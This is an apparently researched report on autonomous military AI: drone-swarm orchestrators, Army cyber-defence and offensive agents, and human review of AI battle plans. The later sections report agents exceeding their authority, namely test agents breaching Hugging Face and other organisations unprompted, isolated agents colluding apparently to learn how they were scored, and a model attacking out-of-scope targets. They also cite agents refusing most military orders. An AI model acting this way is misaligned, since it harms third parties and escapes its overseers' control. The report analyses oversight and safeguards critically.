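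The next step was to turn the plan into instructions. Each vehicle has an API, the set of commands its software accepts, which differs between manufacturers. Fury reads the vehicle's documentation and writes matching commands in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. A drone command might have one field for the operation ("go to"), two for the coordinates and one for the height. Language-model agents use the same kind of request to call other tools. The vehicle keeps its original flight or driving software, so one orchestrator can run a mixed fleet.

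Scout AI also says that Fury gives each vehicle its tasks in natural language, which seems to conflict with its use of JSON. According to TechSpot, the ground vehicle and the drones carried smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which received their share of the mission from the large model and issued their own commands to the driving and flight software. Fury may therefore send natural language to vehicles with a model on board and JSON to those without one.

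Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury is a vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in video and a written instruction and produces actions. Developers make these by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on recordings. Each recording pairs an instruction with a robot's camera footage and actions.

Within minutes, the ground vehicle reached its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for the truck. Scout AI says that once a drone identifies the target, Fury redirects the other vehicles and arranges the next actions by itself. Seconds later, one drone received what TechSpot called "computational clearance" to detonate its charge on impact. Fury then assessed the damage.

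### Approving a plan and approving a strike

TechSpot writes that the strike ran "without real-time human intervention", whereas Scout AI stresses the commander's approval. Both can be right, because they describe different moments. Most likely, the commander approved a plan to destroy a truck, but nobody then approved the attack on the particular truck the drone found. Scout AI doesn't mention a second approval, and it would have had good reason to advertise one.

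Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", which conflates two arrangements. The commander was in the loop for the plan. For the strike, the operator was at most on the loop, and only if there was a working way to stop the drone in its last seconds of flight, which the company doesn't describe.

A commander who approves such a plan can check that destroying a truck makes sense and that the chosen vehicles can do it. But the drone hasn't found the truck yet, so the commander can't check whether it will identify the right one or whether somebody will be standing next to it. Those questions hardly arise on a closed range with a truck put there for the test, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the part of the mission where an unreviewed mistake would do the most harm.

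The agent can also change the plan after approval, which Scout AI presents as a strength. In a hypothetical mission, the agent might still have to decide which drone searches where, which vehicle fits the description, and when to attack. With four options for each decision, there are $4^3 = 64$ possible missions, and the commander has read only one of them. Some of the other 63 may differ only in the route, but in others the agent attacks a different vehicle.

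Under mission command, a patrol leader ordered to destroy a truck may also change the route and choose when to attack. But he normally looks at the truck before he fires, so a person still makes the last check, whereas software apparently made that check in Scout AI's demonstration.

In a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge in January 2026, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the operator's review was tighter than in Scout AI's demonstration, because the operator chose which objects the drones would attack. Nothing in the account suggests that a language model took part.

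An orchestrator could copy that division. The agent could change routes and timing, but it would need new approval to change the target, weapon or area. Ordinary code, not the model, would have to compare each new command with the approved plan.

Scout AI says Fury enforces limits on timing, mission phases and "operational authorities", and its technology chief, Collin Otis, says the software operates under defined rules of engagement. Neither statement makes clear whether code or a model enforces these constraints, a relevant question because the company sells Fury as an alternative to "hand-engineered code".

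The strictest option is for the operator to approve the strike itself. The drone would circle, send back a picture and wait. The delay matters little if the target is a parked truck, but a moving target might escape, and the drone needs a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. It is a separate legal question whether a description in an approved plan counts as an operator's selection of a target under the Pentagon's weapons directive.

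### The Orchestrator contest

The Pentagon wants this kind of software for its whole fleet. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards, which opened on 13 January 2026. The unit runs it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Lieutenant General Frank Donovan led at the time. He wants commanders to state the effects they want, with constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus. He also wants the human, whom he calls "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why.

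Entries must be software only and work with existing vehicles after little modification, according to Next Gen Defense. AI Spectrum India, a less established outlet, reports that they must also convert speech into a universal command format, choose actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs that people can review later. Breaking Defense quotes a requirement that the software work with an intermittent connection, and a warning that it may eventually have to run without cloud access.

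Companies that fail a round leave the competition. The early work is software only, and real vehicles come later. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the Pentagon's names for the later stages. These include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the contest is heading towards complete attacks.

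The Pentagon didn't publicly name the companies it had selected when the contest began, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks. Applied Intuition leads a team with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI, and their bid uses an OpenAI model. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI are also competing. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the two are collaborating on the entire project. Musk signed an open letter in 2015 warning of the dangers of autonomous weapons. Scout AI is probably an entrant too, since TechSpot reports that it was competing for a Pentagon contract to control drone swarms. Its product's full name is Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

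Google advanced in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

OpenAI stayed in the bid, but in a narrow role. People familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that its model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It wouldn't operate the swarm, handle weapons integration or have authority over targets. Some defence officials wanted the same limit on generative AI in general because they worried about models turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

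The effect of this limit depends on the order. The Pentagon's example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", is close to pure translation (USVs are uncrewed boats). But before a vehicle can act on an order to keep enemy trucks from reaching a bridge, someone or something has to decide which trucks count and whether to block the road or blow up the trucks. Donovan's ideal order, which includes effects and priorities, is more like the bridge order than the boat order. If OpenAI's model translated such orders, it would make some of the decisions that OpenAI has ruled out.

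The team could prevent this by restricting OpenAI's model to a short list of movement commands and leaving the rest to Noda AI's drone-control software. That would stay within OpenAI's limit, but the decisions about the trucks would move to another program. A diagram in the bid is compatible with either arrangement, as it places OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator" between the operator and the machines.

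OpenAI would supply only an open model, which others can download and run themselves. This suits a contest whose software may have to work without the cloud. But OpenAI would find it harder to keep its promise to hold its partners to its usage policies, because it wouldn't see the orders soldiers gave the model.

### Three ways an order can go wrong

Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) point out that a drone that flies between preset waypoints can't misinterpret an instruction. It can still go to the wrong place if someone types the wrong coordinates, but anyone who checks the coordinates can find that mistake. With an orchestrator, the model can misinterpret an order even when the order itself is sensible.

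Some orders leave much more to interpretation than others. The first three examples below are from the Pentagon, and the fourth is from New Atlas.

| Order | What the software still has to settle |
|---|---|
| "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" | Spacing and speed |
| "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | Whether each pod shifts by five kilometres or they all gather at one point, and what to do if land is in the way |
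| Hold position, save battery and await orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" | What counts as a threat, and what to do when one crosses |
| "find the red vehicle" | Which red vehicle, and whether to send extra drones to look for it |

The third order is the most worrying, because it leaves out what the boats should do after the threat crosses the line. They could report it, follow it or attack it. A sailor would know from the briefing, or would ask. An orchestrator could ask too, but Breaking Defense describes the goal as software that adapts "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions". With fewer questions from the software, the operator has fewer chances to notice that an order was unclear.

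Speech adds plain mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". Radio operators guard against this by repeating numbers back, and software could do the same.

No automatic check catches the second kind of error. A commander might order a strike on "the truck by the shed" when there are two sheds, each with a truck. The model picks one truck and writes a command with a permitted operation, real coordinates inside the approved area and the number of an armed drone. A format check would reject a height below ground level or an unarmed drone, but it would pass this command even if the model had picked the wrong truck, because the command's form is the same either way.

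Having the commander approve the plan may not help either. If the plan repeats her ambiguous phrase, "the truck by the shed", she will picture the truck she had in mind and approve the plan, but the choice between the two trucks is in a command she never sees. A better screen would mark the coordinates from that command on a map, preferably with a recent picture. Ordinary code can do this, and the commander would then review what the drone will do instead of a model's summary of it.

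New Atlas describes a similar training failure from the Second World War. The Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used Soviet tanks for the training. The dogs' first use in combat was a disaster because they did what they had learned instead of what their handlers wanted.

Corrections can also get lost. The researchers in Defense One warn that agents can absorb a correction in ways military planners can't see. In a layered system like Fury, the message "not that truck" has to pass from the commander through the large model to the drone's own model. If the large model replies "understood", the commander still doesn't know whether the drone has changed course, so she needs confirmation from the drone itself.

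The third error begins when the radio link fails after approval. A simple drone can follow a fixed rule, such as returning to base, but the contest calls for software that keeps working through interruptions. In a hypothetical case, a commander approves a strike on a truck at 10:00 and the link drops at 10:04. A bus stops beside the truck at 10:06, and the drone hits the truck at 10:09. Even if someone saw the bus on another camera and ordered a recall, the order would not reach the drone.

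A drone that goes ahead unless someone stops it will do so whether its supervisor has no objection or cannot get a signal through. Enemy jamming, or just a hill, can therefore remove human review without anyone deciding to give it up.

One remedy is to let the drone strike only if it has received a signal to continue within, say, the last ten seconds. Jamming would then stop the attack instead of letting it proceed without review. Many officers would object that this gives the enemy an easy defence, and that the ability to operate despite jamming is a major reason to want autonomous drones. A compromise is to make approvals expire after a set time, such as an hour for a launcher in empty desert and a minute or two for a truck in a town.

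Losing the link could also change which model controls the drone. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, compared with 20 for one with 10 billion. The large model therefore probably runs on a bigger computer outside the drone. If so, a drone that lost contact would have only the small model to interpret an unexpected bus, and smaller models are usually less capable.

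The contest's rules partly address this. Operators must see a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". When a drone loses contact, a well-designed screen would stop its icon and show the time of last contact, because an operator who saw the icon keep moving along the planned route would believe she could still call the drone back.

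### Success rates

Scout AI has shown one mission and doesn't say how many attempts it made. A system that worked half the time would produce a good video after two attempts on average. To be 95% confident that an orchestrator succeeds in at least 95% of missions, testers would need 59 successes in a row, because

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

The missions would also have to include hard cases, such as two similar trucks, a bystander, an unclear order and a link that fails halfway. In some, the right outcome would be to ask the commander a question or not to strike.

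Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States has to experiment with such systems to remain competitive. According to TechSpot, he also warns that it is hard to verify that the models are reliable and secure. TechSpot notes that related civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping.

Agents can also fail by refusing orders. Defense One reports a paper in which agents built on the best-known language models rejected military commanders' orders about 98% of the time. That rate must depend a good deal on the model and the orders, and it doesn't measure how well a model flies drones. But it helps explain why a defence company would retrain general models, as Scout AI does to produce what its chief executive, Colby Adcock, calls "a warfighter". A model that refuses nearly every order is useless to an army, and it isn't much of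 a safeguard either, since it can't be distinguishing lawful orders from unlawful ones. It is difficult to remove those refusals and still have the software stop when its target turns out to be a bus rather than a truck.

The contest should eventually provide better evidence. It was originally scheduled to last six months, but on 19 November 2026, ten months after it launched, the Pentagon announced only that the programme had advanced. The Pentagon named no winners and will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

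ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Workload is an awkward measure of success because it falls both when software takes over tedious steering and when the operator stops checking what the vehicles do. The results will be much more informative if they include how often a vehicle did something its operator didn't intend.

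The weapons may be fielded soon after this question is answered. The Defense Innovation Unit has promised successful companies immediate follow-on contracts to field their software at scale. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army guidance of 1 October that calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", meaning autonomous artillery and missile strikes, by the 2028 fiscal year. Scout AI estimated in February that Fury needed at least another year of development before it could be deployed. The company has since raised $100 million, according to Sacra.

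## US Army agents for cyber defence and attack

Human review will probably shrink sooner in cyber operations than in strikes or drone missions. One reason is that the Army can put a new network agent to work as fast as it can install software, and can run as many copies as its computing power allows. By contrast, someone has to buy drones, test them and get them within range before an orchestrator can send them anywhere. Attacks on networks also come too fast for people to answer one by one, and defenders can reverse many of their responses within minutes.

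Three Army efforts are at different stages. Task Force Lexington runs agents on the Pentagon's own network under human supervision. Project Griffin, which would let agents respond to an intrusion before an operator acts, became a small pilot in October 2026. ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan for offensive agents. The Army has reportedly picked a bid, but no working tool is known to exist.

### Agents in training

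Army Cyber Command runs, defends and attacks networks for the Army. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people whose only job is to bring AI into the command's work. Within about 45 days they had built agents that copied how human specialists work, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Each agent has a role a person could hold, such as data engineer or host analyst (who checks individual computers for signs of intruders). By August the command also had agents that play the attacker in tests, and 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the Pentagon's network every day.

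At a conference covered in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the task force trains an agent for its role and then sends it on a mission with a human watching. If the agent makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and send it back for retraining. In October, Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, which may mean a plan more than a working team. The Vanguard USA reports that the agents started in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and that people have let them work on the Army's part of the real network "over time".

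Eubank also said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026). In August he had said that humans were "in and on the loop", which are two different arrangements. The routine he describes doesn't quite match either one. Each team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews the work already done, so hours can pass between an agent's action and its review.

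This would matter a lot for an agent that could disconnect computers, but it hardly matters for one that only reads logs and writes reports, because nothing on the network has changed in the meantime. Eubank's statement is most believable if his agents still have to ask permission before doing anything like disconnecting a computer. He suggested as much when he wondered whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent take action.

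The command intends to relax these checks. "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Eubank asked. Staff at his headquarters decide daily and weekly what each agent may do alone, though he said in August that they had not let any agent take on risk by itself. In his public accounts, he doesn't specify what record an agent needs before it gets more freedom. Such a record would also be harder to interpret than a soldier's, because a soldier who learns from a mistake otherwise changes little, while retraining a model to correct one can change how it handles unrelated tasks. An agent that has completed fifty missions successfully may therefore need to repeat some of them after each round of retraining.

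### Griffin and the operator's keyboard

Project Griffin grew out of an exercise in April. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that executives from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Microsoft worked through a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis with Army officials. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the enemy in the scenario used AI to attack Army networks continuously and faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, described the assault as thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

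The Army already has a monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, that Pugh says detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. Griffin wants software to respond to that activity too, so that a "human operator doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly", according to The Vanguard USA.

The Army asked companies for proposals in August and received 108 in about a week. It narrowed these to ten and in October chose two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*, a sum better suited to a trial than to a finished defence of a network as large as the Army's.

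DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the Army's request for agents that would take in data from its network sensors and act through security tools such as Microsoft Defender. For now, they could take seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to patching software. Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly the system may respond, and the system would log all its actions. An undo function would reverse the agents' commands, and a "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds.

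If the switch stops pending actions, at least some actions must wait briefly before they take effect. They presumably go ahead if nobody presses the switch, which would put the administrator on the loop. The milder actions may not wait. But the Army hasn't settled this. In August, Pugh spoke of agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". In October, he mentioned both autonomous responses within limits set by an operator and responses made together with an operator. The Army is still working out which actions it will allow, and will start with its own part of the network.

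The agents are also a new target for attack. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's purchases for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies that if attackers could take over the agents, "now we're exposed". An intruder who controlled an agent would have every permission the Army had given it, including the permission to block other computers.

### What an undo button can undo

Reversibility is the best argument for letting a defensive agent act first and ask later. Suppose the software suspects that an intruder has taken over a computer. Let $p$ be the probability that it is right, $L$ the damage the intruder would do while everyone waited for a person to decide, and $c$ the cost of cutting off a computer that turns out to be fine. Acting at once is the better choice when

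$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

In an invented example, one soldier loses an hour's work if the software wrongly isolates a laptop, and technicians spend 200 hours on repairs if it leaves an intruder alone. Isolating the laptop then makes sense whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1/201, or just under 0.5%.

Disabling a service is different because many people depend on it. If the software wrongly shuts down a mail server that 5,000 people use, and restarting it takes an hour, they lose 5,000 hours in total. Even if an intruder on the server would do ten times as much damage as one on the laptop, the threshold is 5,000/7,000, or about 71%.

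The chance that an alarm is real will often fall between those two thresholds, because most alarms on a large network are probably false. Pugh's 90% is presumably the share of attacks that Panoptic Junction catches, which doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million events in a day are malicious, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the harmless events. It would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 8% would be real. An 8% chance of an attack is enough to justify isolating a laptop but not shutting down the mail server, so a sensible rule would let the agent isolate laptops by itself but make it ask a person about the server.

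The agent's mistake is also easier to catch when it wrongly isolates a laptop. The user will complain, and a person can then review the decision, whereas no one is likely to report an intruder the agent missed.

Even so, reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. A technician can reconnect a laptop after an hour, but if its user was requesting artillery support at the time, people may have died because of the delay. An attacker could also provoke false alarms so that the agent isolates the Army's own computers. Each isolation would be reversible and do little harm, but a thousand at once would be much the same as disabling a service. Ordinary code could prevent this by requiring a person to approve further isolations once the agent has isolated, say, 50 computers in ten minutes.

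The calculation doesn't work on someone else's network, because nobody knows $c$. The Army has no backups of a foreign computer and can't reconnect it afterwards. If an enemy is routing an attack through a hospital's server without the hospital's knowledge, disabling the server could stop the attack but also cut doctors off from their records. The government that owns the network may also retaliate, the kind of escalation researchers study in crisis simulations. A human reviewer wouldn't know all of this either, but she could wait, ask another agency or choose a milder response.

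### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is an agent meant for use on other people's networks. Sam Biddle, a journalist at The Intercept, revealed the plan in October 2026 using documents the Army had given to potential contractors, and Help Net Security summarises his findings. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Georgia, is developing the tool with Army Cyber Command and the Army's cyber innovation centre. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

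The public notice of 16 July asked for a tool to find and neutralise "threats or targets", which could describe a defensive product. A document for contractors makes it clearer that the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and that neutralising a target can mean disabling it permanently. The agents would move through a network, copy themselves onto other devices and erase themselves when they finished, ideally before the victim noticed them.

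The project has moved past solicitation. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and the organisers picked five for an assessment event on 6–8 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026), a French report that relies on Gizmodo, adds that on 8 October the organisers selected one candidate for a future contract. Stanciuc's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) also reports that the Army has made its choice. None of these reports describes a working tool.

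The requirements are almost the reverse of Griffin's. Griffin's agents must keep a complete record, while ECHOTRIBBLE's would destroy themselves. Griffin's operators get a kill switch, which needs a connection, but ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to communicate with the Army as little as possible. They should also work in air-gapped networks, which have no link to the outside, so a recall order might never reach them there. The drone that loses its radio link after a commander has approved a strike poses the same problem, but unlike these agents, it can't copy itself.

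There are sound military reasons for this secrecy. An agent that reports home regularly is easier to detect, and if it leaves a detailed log, the enemy can learn how it works. The Army could ask for less secrecy, but then the tool might fail. So if the Army builds ECHOTRIBBLE as described, people will have to do nearly all their reviewing before they release it. The documents mention triggers that operators can set in advance to determine what the agents attack and where.

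Such triggers may work well for the attack itself without limiting the route it takes. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, did its damage only when it found particular equipment, but it spread to tens of thousands of other computers. Stuxnet contained no language model, and an agent that can find its own way around obstacles could take routes its operators never considered. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, worries that an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had set up a control point there, and disable the utility too.

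William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, compares the agents to 19-year-old Marines. He argues that officers trust these Marines with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to recognise a bad idea, and that publicly available AI lacks this knowledge. The Marines also have a sergeant nearby to supervise them.

Engineers could give each agent limits that would still work if it lost its connection, such as an expiry time, a list of networks it may enter and a maximum number of copies, all enforced in ordinary code. The Army may be planning something like this, but it didn't answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber tools, as a later section explains, so it wouldn't require these limits.

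### Agents that reached real systems

Commercial laboratories' agents have already entered networks without authorisation. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

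In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The breaches went back to April, and one model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

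The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured similar behaviour in a simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model a task with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside the task without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

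An agent evidently doesn't need hostile instructions to attack the wrong target. If METR is right about the motive, the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing the goal of their test in a way its designers hadn't intended, which is also what Anderson fears from ECHOTRIBBLE. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, so a kill switch would have been no use during the attack. OpenAI hadn't noticed that the isolation meant to make supervision unnecessary had failed.

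None of this is evidence about how the Army's agents behave. Eubank told DefenseScoop that his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models because of their cost and the lack of rules for governing AI. Task Force Lexington's agents therefore don't run on the models in these incidents. They also have different tools, narrower jobs and people who look at their work every day. The 29.2% comes from one model on one simulated task with its filters off, so it shouldn't be applied to a host analyst at Army Cyber Command. Griffin may have more in common with the systems in these incidents, since Amazon Web Services sells access to several companies' models and the Army doesn't appear to have announced which ones the pilot will use.

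The gap between the two OpenAI models suggests that if the Army replaces the model inside an agent, the old model's good record will be weak evidence of how well the new one performs.

### The Army's answer

Army officials and their critics have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Sok called it a "reality check" and pointed out that the damage was unintended. He asked his audience to imagine what enemies could do on purpose, and concluded that the Army has to get ahead of them. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," Pugh said in October. He argued that hostile users won't hold back, whatever the rules are.

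This is a strong argument for Griffin and a much weaker one for ECHOTRIBBLE. If thousands of agents attack the Army's network at once, its defences have to respond just as fast, and wrongly blocking a laptop does little harm by comparison. But faster attacks on the Army don't require the Army to launch its own attacks without supervision. An offensive operation can usually wait for a person to check the target, unless the opportunity is about to disappear or the agent is already out of reach.

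On the risk that agents escape control, Eubank says none of his "have strayed to this point" and credits a "tight framework". The Vanguard USA quotes him as saying the command treats each agent like a new human operator with basic skills, and that "they're only allowed to do so much".

There is no reason to doubt this, but it is weak support for the next step. An agent that can't send anything outside its network can't break into another organisation, whatever it would do if it could. Its clean record therefore shows that the guardrails work, but the command plans to loosen them. The command would learn more by counting how often the surrounding code blocks an agent's requests. Making no forbidden requests in 10,000 tasks would justify giving an agent some extra freedom, but in Eubank's terms its record would look the same as that of an agent that made 40 and was stopped each time.

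## How well people check machine recommendations

Human review of Maven's targets, Agent Network's options or a cyber agent's actions works only if someone notices when the software is wrong. The US Air Force has run the most relevant trials, in which software and human crews made the same kinds of plans. It has published a good deal about how many of the software's plans were usable, but apparently nothing about how many of the unusable ones people caught. Survey experiments and two wartime cases provide only partial evidence on how well people catch such errors.

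### The DASH trials

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, try the tools in a simulated war.

In the first round, in April 2025, crews worked on an early step in planning, deciding what they could and should do about an object on the map, such as striking or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. According to an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the software cut the average decision time to one-seventh. Crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

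The second round, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, a difference of 400 times in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave a speed-up of only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, so the two figures probably measure different things. Neither measures how fast a person could check the software's recommendations.

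| Round | Task | Software teams | Speed | Number of options | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out possible actions | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | Decisions 7 times faster with the tools | 3 times as many valid ones | Errors "on par" with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 30 times as many | About 70% for one tool; errors similar to humans' overall |
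| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | No count released | 97% for the best tool, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No count released | No figure released |

In another DASH round in July 2026, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no figures for speed or usable plans.

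The Air Force has withheld the companies' names and hasn't listed which tools used language models. At least some probably did, since Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first round's tools as "agentic AI", and Ohlund warned after the third round about language models that haven't learned military jargon. But nobody outside the trials can tell whether the language models did better or worse than the other software.

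### Plans that looked fine

In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is 300 per problem, and someone who tried to look at every one would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager could read just the top of the list. But about 30% of one tool's recommendations were unusable. If such errors were spread evenly through a list, the chance that the first ten options were all usable would be

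$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

Ohlund said the company could have raised the usable share above 90% by fixing a single algorithm. Major General Robert Claude, another leader of the team, said that some of the plans were viable and some weren't, and that more time to refine and test the code would help (Blumenstein, 2025, *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*).

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives an example of a bad plan, in which software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can stop such a sensor from seeing its target. The aircraft, weapon and target in a plan like this could all be real and available, so to reject it, a battle manager has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there.

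Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle tactical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. People would probably hand over details such as whether cloud will interfere with an infrared sensor. A commander could then answer all the larger questions correctly and still send a crew into danger with a weapon that won't work in those conditions.

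### The 97% figure

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026) reports that the most impressive result came in the third round, when 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human crews'. This compares the best of several tools with human performance in general. The average for the tools and the method evaluators used to judge plans are not public.

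The conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their training, with an hour to solve them and about 20 pages to read beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software received the same pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its algorithm could use. Crews might also have done better if they had had a week to prepare their notes.

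Weather is a bigger problem for the result. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced weather effects themselves, such as an airfield closure. The round may therefore have offered few chances to repeat the infrared mistake from two months earlier. It is encouraging that Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but the term wouldn't usually cover a plan to use an infrared weapon against a target under cloud, since everything in the plan exists.

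The 48% still matters. Real crises are unfamiliar and stressful, and software that can retain everything in 20 pages is useful. The figure is also a reason to worry about review, because a crew that can't write a usable plan for an unfamiliar problem may not recognise an unusable one either, although checking a plan is often easier than writing it.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version of the trials, called MASH, in which different companies' tools passed their results to one another. One tool identified objects, another matched them with weapons or other resources, and a third wrote courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A person reviewing the final plan would have to trace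 a mistake back through two earlier tools, possibly from other companies.

Ohlund expects people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as the tools improve. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he defines "on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". That person is still in the loop in the usual sense, but she no longer helps create the options, so she loses one way she might have learned enough to judge them.

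### Nine thousand people and an aeroplane

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

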